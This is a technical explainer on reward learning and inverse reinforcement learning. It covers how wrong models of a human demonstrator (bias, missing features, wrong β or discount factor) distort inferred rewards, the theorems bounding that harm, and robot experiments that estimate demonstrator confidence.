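# Detecting and hedging against wrong models of the demonstrator in reward learning

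## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and how the human model can be wrong

Reward learning is the area of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from their behaviour. Its best-established branch is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer writes a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number, higher for better, and the machine finds behaviour that scores well on it. IRL instead starts with a record of behaviour, such as a drive or the path of a robot arm that someone has guided by hand, and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

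Rewards are inferred from behaviour because few tasks come with a reward anyone can write down. Chess is an exception, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but there is no such rule for scrambling an egg or choosing a pleasant way to cycle home. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both the machine-learning work and an older tradition in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) name route-finding in Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Google's engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of routes by 16 to 24%.

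A record of someone's behaviour doesn't show what they wanted, so the learner (the program that does the inferring) needs a human model to infer a reward from it. A human model is an assumption about how a reward produces the behaviour of the demonstrator, the person whose actions serve as evidence. The simplest one assumes that people always do what is best by their own standards. This is known to be unrealistic, and the usual replacements are only somewhat more realistic. If the human model is wrong, the learner can draw a false conclusion about what someone wants even from good evidence.

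### States, actions and features

IRL describes the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the person acts. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on wrong models in IRL, give the example of a car. The states are its positions and orientations, the actions are signals to the steering and brakes, and the rule is the way the car responds. A policy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. Its value is the average total reward from following it, usually with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

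Searching over every conceivable reward function is hopeless without some structure, so the designer commonly picks a list of features, which are measured aspects of behaviour, and assumes that the reward is their weighted sum:

r(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙφₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), the φs are the features and the θs are the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) adopted this form for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off one desirable thing against another. The form is still standard. For example, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes a reward that is linear in features the learner already has. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations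 and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses three features for a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table: the speed of the motion, the distance to the table and the closeness to a laptop. To learn what the person wants, the robot then only has to learn three weights. The learner's hypothesis space is the set of all weightings it considers.

Even with so few numbers to find, behaviour is seldom enough to identify a single reward, because many different rewards make the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

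### Bayesian IRL and the Boltzmann model

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on picking a single winner and kept a probability for every candidate. The learner starts from a prior, its probabilities before it sees any behaviour, and updates them by Bayes' rule:

P(r | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | r) × P(r)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the learner's probabilities after seeing the behaviour. The human model determines the likelihood, P(behaviour | r), which is the probability of the observed behaviour if r were what the person wanted. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward and follows one policy throughout. The second assumption lets the learner calculate the likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of the separate actions. A demonstrator who is experimenting violates the first assumption, and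 one who is still learning the task violates the second.

For the probability of a single choice, the standard formula is the Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a choice c from a set of options C. In its simpler form it reads:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C

The probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how steeply. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as β goes to infinity the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1. If the rewards of two options differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. With two options, the formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. It is the usual model for learning from comparisons, including the comparisons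 of answers that developers use to train language models.

The formula applies to many kinds of behaviour because C can be almost anything. In a comparison, C contains the two items shown, and in a demonstration it contains every trajectory the person could have produced. Jeon and colleagues treat pressing a robot's off switch as a choice between switching it off and not intervening, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than stopping. For step-by-step behaviour, where an action matters mostly for what it leads to, Ramachandran and Amir replace r(c) with the action's long-run value, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards.

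β and the size of the reward are entangled. Double all the weights and halve β, and every probability stays the same, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall length of the weight vector before they read anything into β. There is also some disagreement about what the randomness stands for. Economists, Rawat and Rust explain, attribute it to things the person saw and the analyst did not, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's version treats it as error. The formulas are close relatives, which is convenient and also a little dangerous, because a careless person and a missing variable can look alike in the data.

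### Where the human model fails

Skalse and Abate (2023) write in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that most IRL algorithms use one of three human models: perfect optimality, the Boltzmann model, or a close relative that maximises causal entropy. All three assume that the person does what is best, with at most some noise. The paper behind that article, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defines a human model as a function f that maps each reward to a policy. The model is misspecified if f differs from g, the function the demonstrator actually follows. Roboticists such as Bobu and colleagues also call a hypothesis space misspecified when it lacks the true reward. Skalse and Abate think it is unrealistic to expect a human model with no misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

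The person may care about a feature that the learner does not represent. Bobu and colleagues describe someone in a kitchen who pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. If distance to the table is not one of the robot's features, no weighting of those features can represent this preference, and the robot will attribute the push to something it does measure, such as speed.

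The person may also plan with a bias. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. One learner assumes that she is optimal apart from Boltzmann noise. After six days of waiting, it is very confident that the paper matters less to her than the tedium of writing it, since a rational person who wanted it done would have started on day one. When she does finish, the learner attributes her delay to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second learner allows for hyperbolic discounting, a disproportionate preference for immediate over delayed rewards that psychologists have documented in people. From the same behaviour, it never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the paper.

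The Alice problem also arises in training language models. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that developers typically use one value of β for all annotators and all questions, which treats systematic bias as uniform noise. Their stock example is the Linda problem. People read a description of a former student activist, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, even though the first can't be more probable than the second. Collecting more data tends to cancel out random errors, but not an error that most people make in the same direction.

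The learner can also have the wrong value of β. Suppose a shopper on the phone takes the first of two cartons of milk, and the learner initially thinks it equally likely that this carton is worth 1 more to her than the second or 1 less. After seeing her choice, the learner is 99.3% sure she values the first carton more if β is 5, but only 62% sure if β is 0.5. The higher figure is too confident if she was barely looking, while the lower one gives her choice too little weight if she reads labels carefully. A single number may also be too crude. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that standard IRL assumes the same pattern of attention across features in every demonstration, although a person may attend to one feature now and another later.

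Sometimes the person chose from fewer options than the learner assumes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a supermarket with two packs of peanuts, one expensive and in flashy packaging, the other cheaper, plainly packaged and containing more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A learner that assumes she considered both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. This kind of mistake is easy to catch when the person chooses something the learner had ruled out, but here the learner already counted the flashy pack among her options.

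Finally, the person may have seen something the learner did not record. Suppose a driver turns off the main road because a handwritten sign warns of a burst water main. The log holds only positions and speeds, so the detour looks like a preference for side streets. The person may also lack information that the learner has. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone sets out for a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes this person knew about the closure infers that they wanted something else, perhaps a walk.

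A more accurate human model helps, but accuracy at predicting behaviour is a poor test of whether the model has correctly identified what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on dull work for the sake of a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys dull work is right 99% of the time, and could easily score higher than one that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong. More of the same data may not help, because different combinations of user and environment can produce the same behaviour. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a case where no passive observer could distinguish the behaviour of a biased user in one environment from that of an unbiased user in a rescaled one.

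### A goal that is not on the list

A small example shows how a learner can be confident and wrong at once. A household robot watches someone get up from the sofa. It has two goals on file, the kitchen and the front door. This time the person is going to shut a window. The robot sorts walks into ten rough routes, and people bound for the kitchen take the route it has just seen 2 times in 100, while people bound for the front door take it once in 1,000. So the likelihoods are 0.02 and 0.001. With equal priors,

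P(kitchen | walk) = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.0100 / 0.0105 ≈ 0.95

The robot is now about 95% sure of a goal under which this walk was a one-in-fifty oddity.

Bayes' rule hides this problem because it divides by the total over the hypotheses being considered, so the posterior probabilities add up to 1 however poorly all the hypotheses predicted the behaviour. The likelihoods affect the posterior only through their ratio, here 20 to 1, so making both a thousand times smaller would not change it. More data can make the problem worse. If the person takes the same route the next evening, the ratio becomes 400 to 1 and the posterior for the kitchen rises to 99.75%, while the probability that someone who wants the kitchen would take that route twice falls to 4 in 10,000.

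The posterior therefore shows which hypothesis is best, but not whether any of them is good. Bobu and colleagues criticise methods that carefully track their uncertainty for assuming that one of the hypotheses is correct and using human input only to judge which one.

Answering the other question requires a comparison with a hypothesis outside the list. A low likelihood proves nothing by itself, because a long walk recorded to the centimetre is very improbable even under the right goal. In the example, a reasonable comparison is a person who wanders at random and takes each of the ten routes with probability 0.1, five times the probability under the kitchen goal. If the robot adds random wandering as a third hypothesis with an equal prior, it gets 83% of the posterior, with 17% left for the kitchen and under 1% for the door. The person is not actually wandering, and the window explains the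 behaviour, but the robot now has a sign that its two goals do not. Random wandering is the Boltzmann model at β = 0, which is why some robot methods estimate β and treat a low value as a warning.

### Detection and hedging

Detection means noticing that the behaviour fits none of the learner's explanations well. For example, a robot might add random wandering to its list of explanations, find that this fits best, and stop to ask the person where they are going. Hedging means acting so that a wrong explanation does less harm. A robot that keeps out of the way until the person has sat down again is hedging, and it may never find out that its list of explanations was incomplete.

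Tests of fit cannot detect a wrong model that happens to fit the behaviour. If the window had been next to the kitchen, the walk would have looked like an ordinary trip to the fridge, and no test of that walk alone could have revealed the error. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method and expect it to worsen as hypothesis spaces become more expressive, because some hypothesis will then explain almost any single input. The tests can also raise false alarms when a clumsy person pursues a goal that is already in the hypothesis space. A missing feature, a habit of procrastination and a sign by the roadside can all cause the same drop in fit, so the drop alone does not show which is responsible.

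Hedging requires a set of alternative rewards or human models. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimises its expected loss over the posterior by acting optimally for the posterior's average reward. For the robot with two goals, that average is roughly 95% kitchen and 5% front door, and the window gets no weight. Averaging over several human models, or preparing for the worst plausible reward, protects only against the errors someone thought to include. It also reduces performance when the original model was right. For example, a robot that always keeps out of the way carries no cups. The usual measure of the damage is regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one.

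Five kinds of study provide evidence on how well detection and hedging work. Theorems show how a given error can affect the inferred reward, under exact assumptions about the error. Robot experiments with people use real demonstrators, but so far mostly on simple tasks with a handful of features. Tests on recorded choices check whether any reward could explain what someone did, which is useful because the true reward is unknown. In studies with simulated demonstrators, the researcher specifies both the reward and the bias and can measure regret directly, but only for biases the researcher thought of. Preference data for language models consist largely of choices between two answers, and the Boltzmann model's assumptions directly affect the reward inferred from them, which is then used to train the system.

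## Theorems on the harm a wrong human model does and on what behaviour can reveal

Nobody has a perfect human model, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the inferred reward. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, every improvement in the model makes the learner safer. But if small errors can cause large ones, a learner that predicts people almost perfectly may still be badly wrong about what they want. Researchers have proved theorems supporting each possibility, under different assumptions.

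### A nearly perfect model and a badly wrong reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies a learner that knows the form of the reward but not its parameters θ, such as the weights on its features. The learner picks the θ under which its human model gives the recorded actions the highest probability. This maximum likelihood estimate is a single value, not a posterior over θ. The reward error is the squared distance between the estimate and the true parameters.

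They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in a given state is

KL = Σ π\*(a) · log(π\*(a) / π̃(a)), where the sum runs over the actions a

Here π\*(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and π̃(a) is its probability under the learner's model. The divergence is zero if the two probabilities are equal for every action. If someone takes the stairs rather than the lift 60% of the time and the model gives a probability of 50%, the divergence is about 0.02.

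Their first theorem applies to any environment with continuous actions, any human model and any finite set of recorded actions. In each case, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong.

The paper illustrates this with a person who chooses a number between 0 and 1. The parameter θ is the number the person likes best, and the learner observes a single choice, 1. A learner with a Boltzmann model concludes that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people who prefer numbers near 0 are a billion times likelier than the model predicts to choose a number within a tiny interval around 1, and only there. A choice in that interval is then strong evidence that θ is near 0. Yet this deviation from the model hardly affects the divergence, because the interval can be so narrow that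 people almost never choose a number in it.

The general proof puts a spike of this kind on every recorded action, but only for one particular reward, which can lie far from the learner's guess. With n recorded actions and spikes of width δ, the divergence is at most proportional to nδ, so narrower spikes make it as small as desired. Hong and colleagues state that the reward error then exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The factor of one half is too high in general. If the learner's guess falls in the middle of a one-dimensional range, no candidate is more than half the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of that largest squared distance, which is still very large.

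The proof needs continuous actions because a spike can't be arbitrarily narrow when actions are discrete. If someone has only two buttons to press, a model that is badly wrong about how often they press one has a large divergence.

Hong and colleagues think such a demonstrator is unlikely in practice. The quirk would have to occur at exactly the actions that ended up in the data. The person would also almost never produce those data, because all the spikes together hold almost no probability. Each recorded action is the most likely only in the sense that the probability density peaks there.

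### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Their second theorem excludes spikes by assumption. For each action, plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameters. The theorem requires this graph to be a dome that curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c, a property called strong log-concavity. Under this condition,

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

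The expectation is over the data sets the person might produce, and the average is over the states they visit, given their true reward.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing how well the candidate rewards predict the person's actions. Each candidate's score is the average of minus the log-probability that the learner's model gives those actions under that reward, so lower is better. No score can fall below a floor set by the person's own randomness, and the true reward scores exactly the KL divergence above that floor. The learner's guess has the lowest score, so the true reward scores worse than the guess by at most the KL divergence. But the scores curve upward by at least c, so a reward at distance d from the guess scores at least c·d²/2 worse. For the true reward, c·d²/2 is therefore at most the KL divergence, which rearranges to the bound. This argument needs the dome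 shape only for the learner's model, although the paper assumes it for the person's behaviour as well.

If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a distance of about 0.2. Because the bound applies to the square, reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the distance by only a factor of 10.

The size of c depends on how much behaviour responds to the reward. One example is a Boltzmann choice between two options at β = 1, where θ is the difference in their rewards. If θ lies between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2 and the factor 2/c is about 10. If θ can be as large as 5, where the person picks the better option 99.3% of the time, c drops below 0.007 and the factor rises to about 300. Someone that consistent behaves almost identically whether θ is 5 or 6, so a slight error in the model can change the estimate of θ a lot.

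Log-concavity also means that steadily raising a reward parameter cannot make an action less popular and then more popular again. This often seems reasonable, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But planning can break the pattern even when the person's psychology is ordinary. The paper's counterexample is a three-by-three grid where going up from the centre is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4, but not between 4 and 6, and then is again between 6 and 10. If a learner sees someone go up from the centre, θ could be in either of two separate ranges, and a small error in the model could lead the learner to infer the wrong one.

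Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. If the person discounts later rewards by a factor γ\* per step and the learner assumes γ̃, the average divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R the largest possible reward. A similar formula covers people with false beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. Both bounds shrink in proportion to the bias, but their constants are very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of 500. Two plausible policies over five actions would never differ by anything like that much, so here the formula guarantees nothing useful.

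### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

The experiments give a better idea of the likely size of the errors. In the simplest, a simulated demonstrator crosses an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal worth 3. It must avoid lava, it can settle instead at a waypoint worth 1, and 30% of its moves go in an unintended direction. The learner has to infer the goal's value, which is between 1 and 4. Some demonstrators underestimate how often moves go astray, so they head for the goal even when the waypoint is close and safe. Others are short-sighted and settle for the waypoint too readily.

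On three such boards, reward errors were small when divergences were small, as the theorem predicts. As the false belief about stray moves grew, the reward error rose faster on one board than on the other two, and so did the divergence. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the size of the false belief.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown part of the reward is the pad's horizontal position, which the learner infers from how the pilot flies. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning to fly.

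They then collected flights from ten people, using simpler controls. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and used it as the demonstrator. They gave the learner a series of human models, starting with near-optimal flying and mixing in more and more of the imitation. The reward error fell as the mixture approached the imitation, and no small error in the model produced a terrible reward.

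This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the learner had only one number to find and the mixtures moved in a straight line towards the correct model. In practice, an improvement to the human model may fix one bias and leave another. If the two had been cancelling out, the inferred reward would get worse. Hong and colleagues also warn that anyone who relies on their bound where log-concavity fails could end up with a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

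### Small errors that reverse a preference

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring reward errors by numerical distance. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 puts it far from the original, although it still ranks all policies in the same order. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for drinking tea are almost equal, but they make opposite behaviour optimal.

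Their own distance depends on how two rewards rank policies. To compute it, they remove from each reward the parts that don't affect the ranking, such as a constant added everywhere, scale what is left to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when the two rankings are the same and 1 when they are opposite. Almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5. A small distance guarantees that regret is a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

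They use this distance to define robustness. As before, f is the learner's human model and g is the function the demonstrator actually follows. The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ under consideration,

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε

If a person who wants R₂ behaves in a way that the learner attributes to R₁, the two rewards are never more than ε apart. Three further conditions must hold: the learner's model f must differ from the function that describes how the person actually behaves, the learner must also infer a reward within ε of the true one when f is correct, and the person must never produce a policy that is impossible under f.

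The equation f(R₁) = g(R₂) describes a perfect fit, so this definition concerns exactly the errors that a test of fit cannot catch. Such errors are easy to make if the learner considers every possible reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is exactly the Boltzmann policy for some reward. With enough data, the learner will therefore find a reward that perfectly fits anyone with such a policy, whatever their biases. A test of fit can detect a wrong model only if the designer has restricted the hypothesis space, for example to weightings of three features.

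Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann learner can tolerate exactly those demonstrators who act like Boltzmann choosers with a reward within ε of what they really want. Behaviour close to the model's is not enough, because the paper proves that no continuous human model guarantees an error below the maximum of 1 if the person's policy may differ from the model's even slightly. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, and the Boltzmann model is continuous.

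For example, at β = 1, a person for whom tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, while a person for whom coffee is worth 0.01 more picks tea 49.75% of the time. When preferences are this weak, a shift of half a percentage point in behaviour reverses the inferred preference.

A designer can't avoid the problem by ruling out very small rewards, because a reward can be large in ways that have no effect on the choice, such as 100 for any drink plus 0.01 for tea. A faint preference in the data also doesn't show that the person cares little, because choices alone can't separate β from the size of the reward. Someone who picks tea 50.25% of the time may be nearly indifferent, or may care a lot and choose very carelessly.

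Skalse and Abate also prove that, for all the standard human models, any error in the discount factor, however small, removes every guarantee better than 0.5. Suppose a person can walk to a shop directly or through a park. Reward B is the same as reward A, except that it adds 950 for entering the park and subtracts 1,000 for the step from the park to the shop. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95, these changes cancel out, because 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, so this person behaves identically under A and B. For a machine that plans with a discount factor of 0.94, the changes favour the park by 950 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 10. If the direct route was better by 1 under A, the machine should walk directly under A and through the park under B. The learner infers the same reward from the same behaviour in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

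Errors about how the world responds to actions have the same effect. In one of the paper's examples, the demonstrator moves on a slippery grid, where an attempt to go right is equally likely to end straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. One reward might give 1 for each of these outcomes. Another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If each reward gives the matching leftward moves the same values with the opposite sign, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid with no slipping, the first reward sends the agent right and the second sends it left.

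### How the two sets of results fit together

Hong and colleagues bound the reward error in proportion to the error in the discount factor, while Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor can be disastrous. Both results hold because they concern different sets of rewards and use different distances.

In the example of the faint preference for tea, the rewards 0.01 and −0.01 differ by 0.02, so their squared distance is 0.0004. A learner that confuses them has made a negligible error by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's. Which measure is more useful depends on how the inferred reward is used. If a machine maximises it, the sign matters much more than the size.

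Hong and colleagues' theorem does not cover the park example. A person with a discount factor of 0.95 behaves identically under A, B and every reward in between, so the log-probability is constant between A and B, and c is zero. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption does not hold in most real problems. They also criticise log-concavity as an opaque condition that the earlier paper leaves mostly unexamined.

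However, the park example needs strange rewards. To overturn a difference of 1 between the routes, the reward that cancels out must exceed 100 when the discount factors differ by 0.01, and 10,000 when they differ by 0.0001. A designer who knows that the person's reward contains no huge sums that cancel out can rule such cases out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards might remove some of their negative results, provided the restricted set still contains the true reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme case in which the reward is known to attach to a single transition between states. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best, so the argument about wrong discount factors doesn't apply.

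Skalse and Abate's definition is also worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards invalidates a guarantee, even if such pairs almost never occur. For a reward with a few parameters that all visibly affect behaviour, Hong and colleagues' bound is probably the better guide. In a large neural network, many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, so the bound may not apply. Skalse and Abate's warning is then more relevant, although their theorems do not show how often the bad cases occur.

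### Why a wrong β does less damage

Some errors do much less harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a Boltzmann learner with the wrong β still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly, if everything else in the model is right. A wrong β is the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates by this standard. A weaker standard requires only that the inferred reward have the same optimal policies as the true one. By that standard, the Boltzmann model works for any demonstrator who takes every action with some probability and the best actions with the highest probability, such as a person who does the best thing nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is perfectly optimal tolerates no error by either standard.

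Villin and colleagues bound the harm from assuming a wrong β. Their learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, and their measure of performance includes a bonus for acting randomly, which is smaller when β is larger. The best policy then depends only on the product of β and the reward. If the expert's true value is β\* and the learner assumes β, the demonstrations look exactly like those of an expert with the assumed β whose reward is β\*/β times the true one. Judged by the true reward and the assumed β, the expert falls short of the best policy by an amount at most proportional to (β\*/β − 1)². That factor is 0.01 if the true value is 10% above the assumed one, and 1 if it is twice the assumed one. Changing the reward's scale lowers performance here because the size of the reward determines how much randomness is worthwhile.

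The result extends to any expert who acts optimally for a reward close to the true one. Up to constant factors, the loss from using the inferred reward is then at most the usual estimation error plus the expert's own shortfall. More demonstrations reduce the estimation error but not the shortfall. The learner can therefore do about as well as the expert, which is reassuring if the expert is good. However, a single reward close to the true one has to explain the expert's behaviour in every available environment. The result doesn't cover a person whose bias makes them seem to want quite different things in different environments.

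The rescaling argument also depends on β being the same for all choices. Suppose a shopper reads labels carefully when buying food but grabs whatever is nearest when buying soap. A learner with one β will underestimate how much the shopper cares about the qualities of soap relative to those of food, which can change the ranking of whole shopping baskets.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

So far, the learner has had a fixed human model that was somewhat wrong. The learner could instead infer the human model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They call the human model a planner, p, and write p(R) for the policy it produces from a reward R. The learner observes the policy and looks for a pair (p, R) that produces it.

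For every policy and every reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. This theorem has a one-line proof, because a planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy meets the condition.

Three explanations fit a person who drinks tea rather than coffee every morning. They may be rational and prefer tea. They may be anti-rational, meaning they reliably pick what they like least, and prefer coffee. Or they may drink tea purely from habit, whatever they want, in which case their choice is no evidence of their preferences. In the paper's notation, if the planner-reward pair (p, R) fits a policy, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward as its negative.

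This ambiguity is worse than the familiar one, in which several rewards make the same policy optimal. Watching an optimal person in enough different environments can resolve the familiar kind, up to harmless changes such as rescaling. That doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because the policy in the theorem already covers every situation the person could face. Armstrong and Mindermann combine their theorem with an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a machine does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward that the behaviour has not ruled out.

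Results of this kind usually disappear once the learner prefers simple explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann check whether simplicity helps. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into a pair, such as a planner that always outputs the policy with a reward of zero, or a perfectly greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These pairs are among the simplest that fit, even though they explain nothing. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost no code, so the preference for tea and its opposite are about equally simple.

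Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than these empty ones. It has to include, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. The argument about signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

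The theorem limits detection, because no test of fit can separate pairs that predict the same behaviour. The likelihood ratio between the tea lover and the anti-rational coffee lover is always 1, so a learner that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the tea lover will still be at 99 to 1 after ten thousand mornings. Tests of fit remain useful for pairs that predict different behaviour, such as a procrastinator and a person who plans consistently.

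Hedging also depends entirely on the prior in such cases. If the tea lover's reward is R, the coffee lover's is −R. If the prior favours the tea lover 99 to 1, the average reward is 0.99R − 0.01R = 0.98R, and the machine serves tea as if it were certain. At even odds, the average is zero and the machine is indifferent between all drinks. Planning for the worse case does not help either, because whatever pleases one person displeases the other equally.

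Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must build in "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply, such as that people are not systematically anti-rational. Humans can judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that were not learned from observation.

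The theorem is therefore a much stronger objection to a learner that assumes nothing about people than to one that assumes a little. Armstrong and Mindermann see plenty of room between assuming only simplicity and assuming the Boltzmann model, and they think it is promising to start from a roughly rational planner and adjust it to the data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the impossibility results apply to a learner that infers the reward and the human model at the same time from a single stream of data. They contrast this with experiments by Shah and colleagues, who learned the two in separate steps and still had significant practical difficulties. Such a method can avoid the impossibility result if someone tells the learner the true reward for some tasks, because rational and anti-rational planners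 predict different behaviour once the reward is known. But the learner then has to assume that this information is correct and that the person plans in the same way on other tasks.

Another way to tell possible rewards apart is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only to four tens, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. These rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read the code and see whether the decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. This works only if the engineer interprets the code's variables correctly,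 and with a human Alice, someone would have to interpret her brain in the same way.

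## Robot experiments that estimate confidence in demonstrations and corrections

The robot arm that Bobu and colleagues used considers only weightings of three features (speed, distance to the table and closeness to a laptop). If someone guides the arm along a path that suits none of these weightings, the path is evidence that the list of features is incomplete. Bobu and colleagues quantify this evidence by estimating β from the person's input. They call the estimate situational confidence, and they adapted the idea from earlier work on predicting where pedestrians will walk.

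Four of the same researchers had already published a version for physical corrections in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). The 2020 paper adds demonstrations and reports the same correction experiments with the same statistics, so the two papers are not separate evidence on corrections.

### Inferring β together with the weights

In most Bayesian IRL, the designer chooses β in advance. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this was still the usual practice, and its experiments in small grid worlds show that the choice matters. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a noisier expert than the true one.

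Bobu and colleagues instead treat β as unknown and keep a joint posterior over pairs of weights and β:

P(θ, β | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

The likelihood P(ξ | θ, β) is the Boltzmann model, with every possible trajectory as an option. Bobu and colleagues write it in terms of cost, the negative of reward, so people prefer lower-cost trajectories.

Suppose a robot considers two weightings, one that penalises only distance from the table and one that penalises only closeness to the laptop, and two values of β, 0 and 3. All four pairs start out equally likely. The person can choose a route that stays low over the table, one that goes round the laptop, or one that keeps the cup away from their body. The low route has a cost of 0 under the table weighting, the route round the laptop has a cost of 0 under the laptop weighting, and all other costs are 1. If the person takes the low route, the table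 weighting with β = 3 gets 56% of the posterior, more than any other pair. The route away from the person's body has a probability of 4.5% at β = 3 and 33% at β = 0 under either weighting, so if the person takes it, the posterior puts 88% on β = 0 and leaves the two weightings tied.

The benefit is clearer if the body-avoiding route has a slightly lower cost under one weighting, say 1 under the table weighting and 2 under the laptop weighting. A robot with β fixed at 3 would then be 95% sure that the person cares about the table, while the robot that also considers β = 0 would be only 53% sure.

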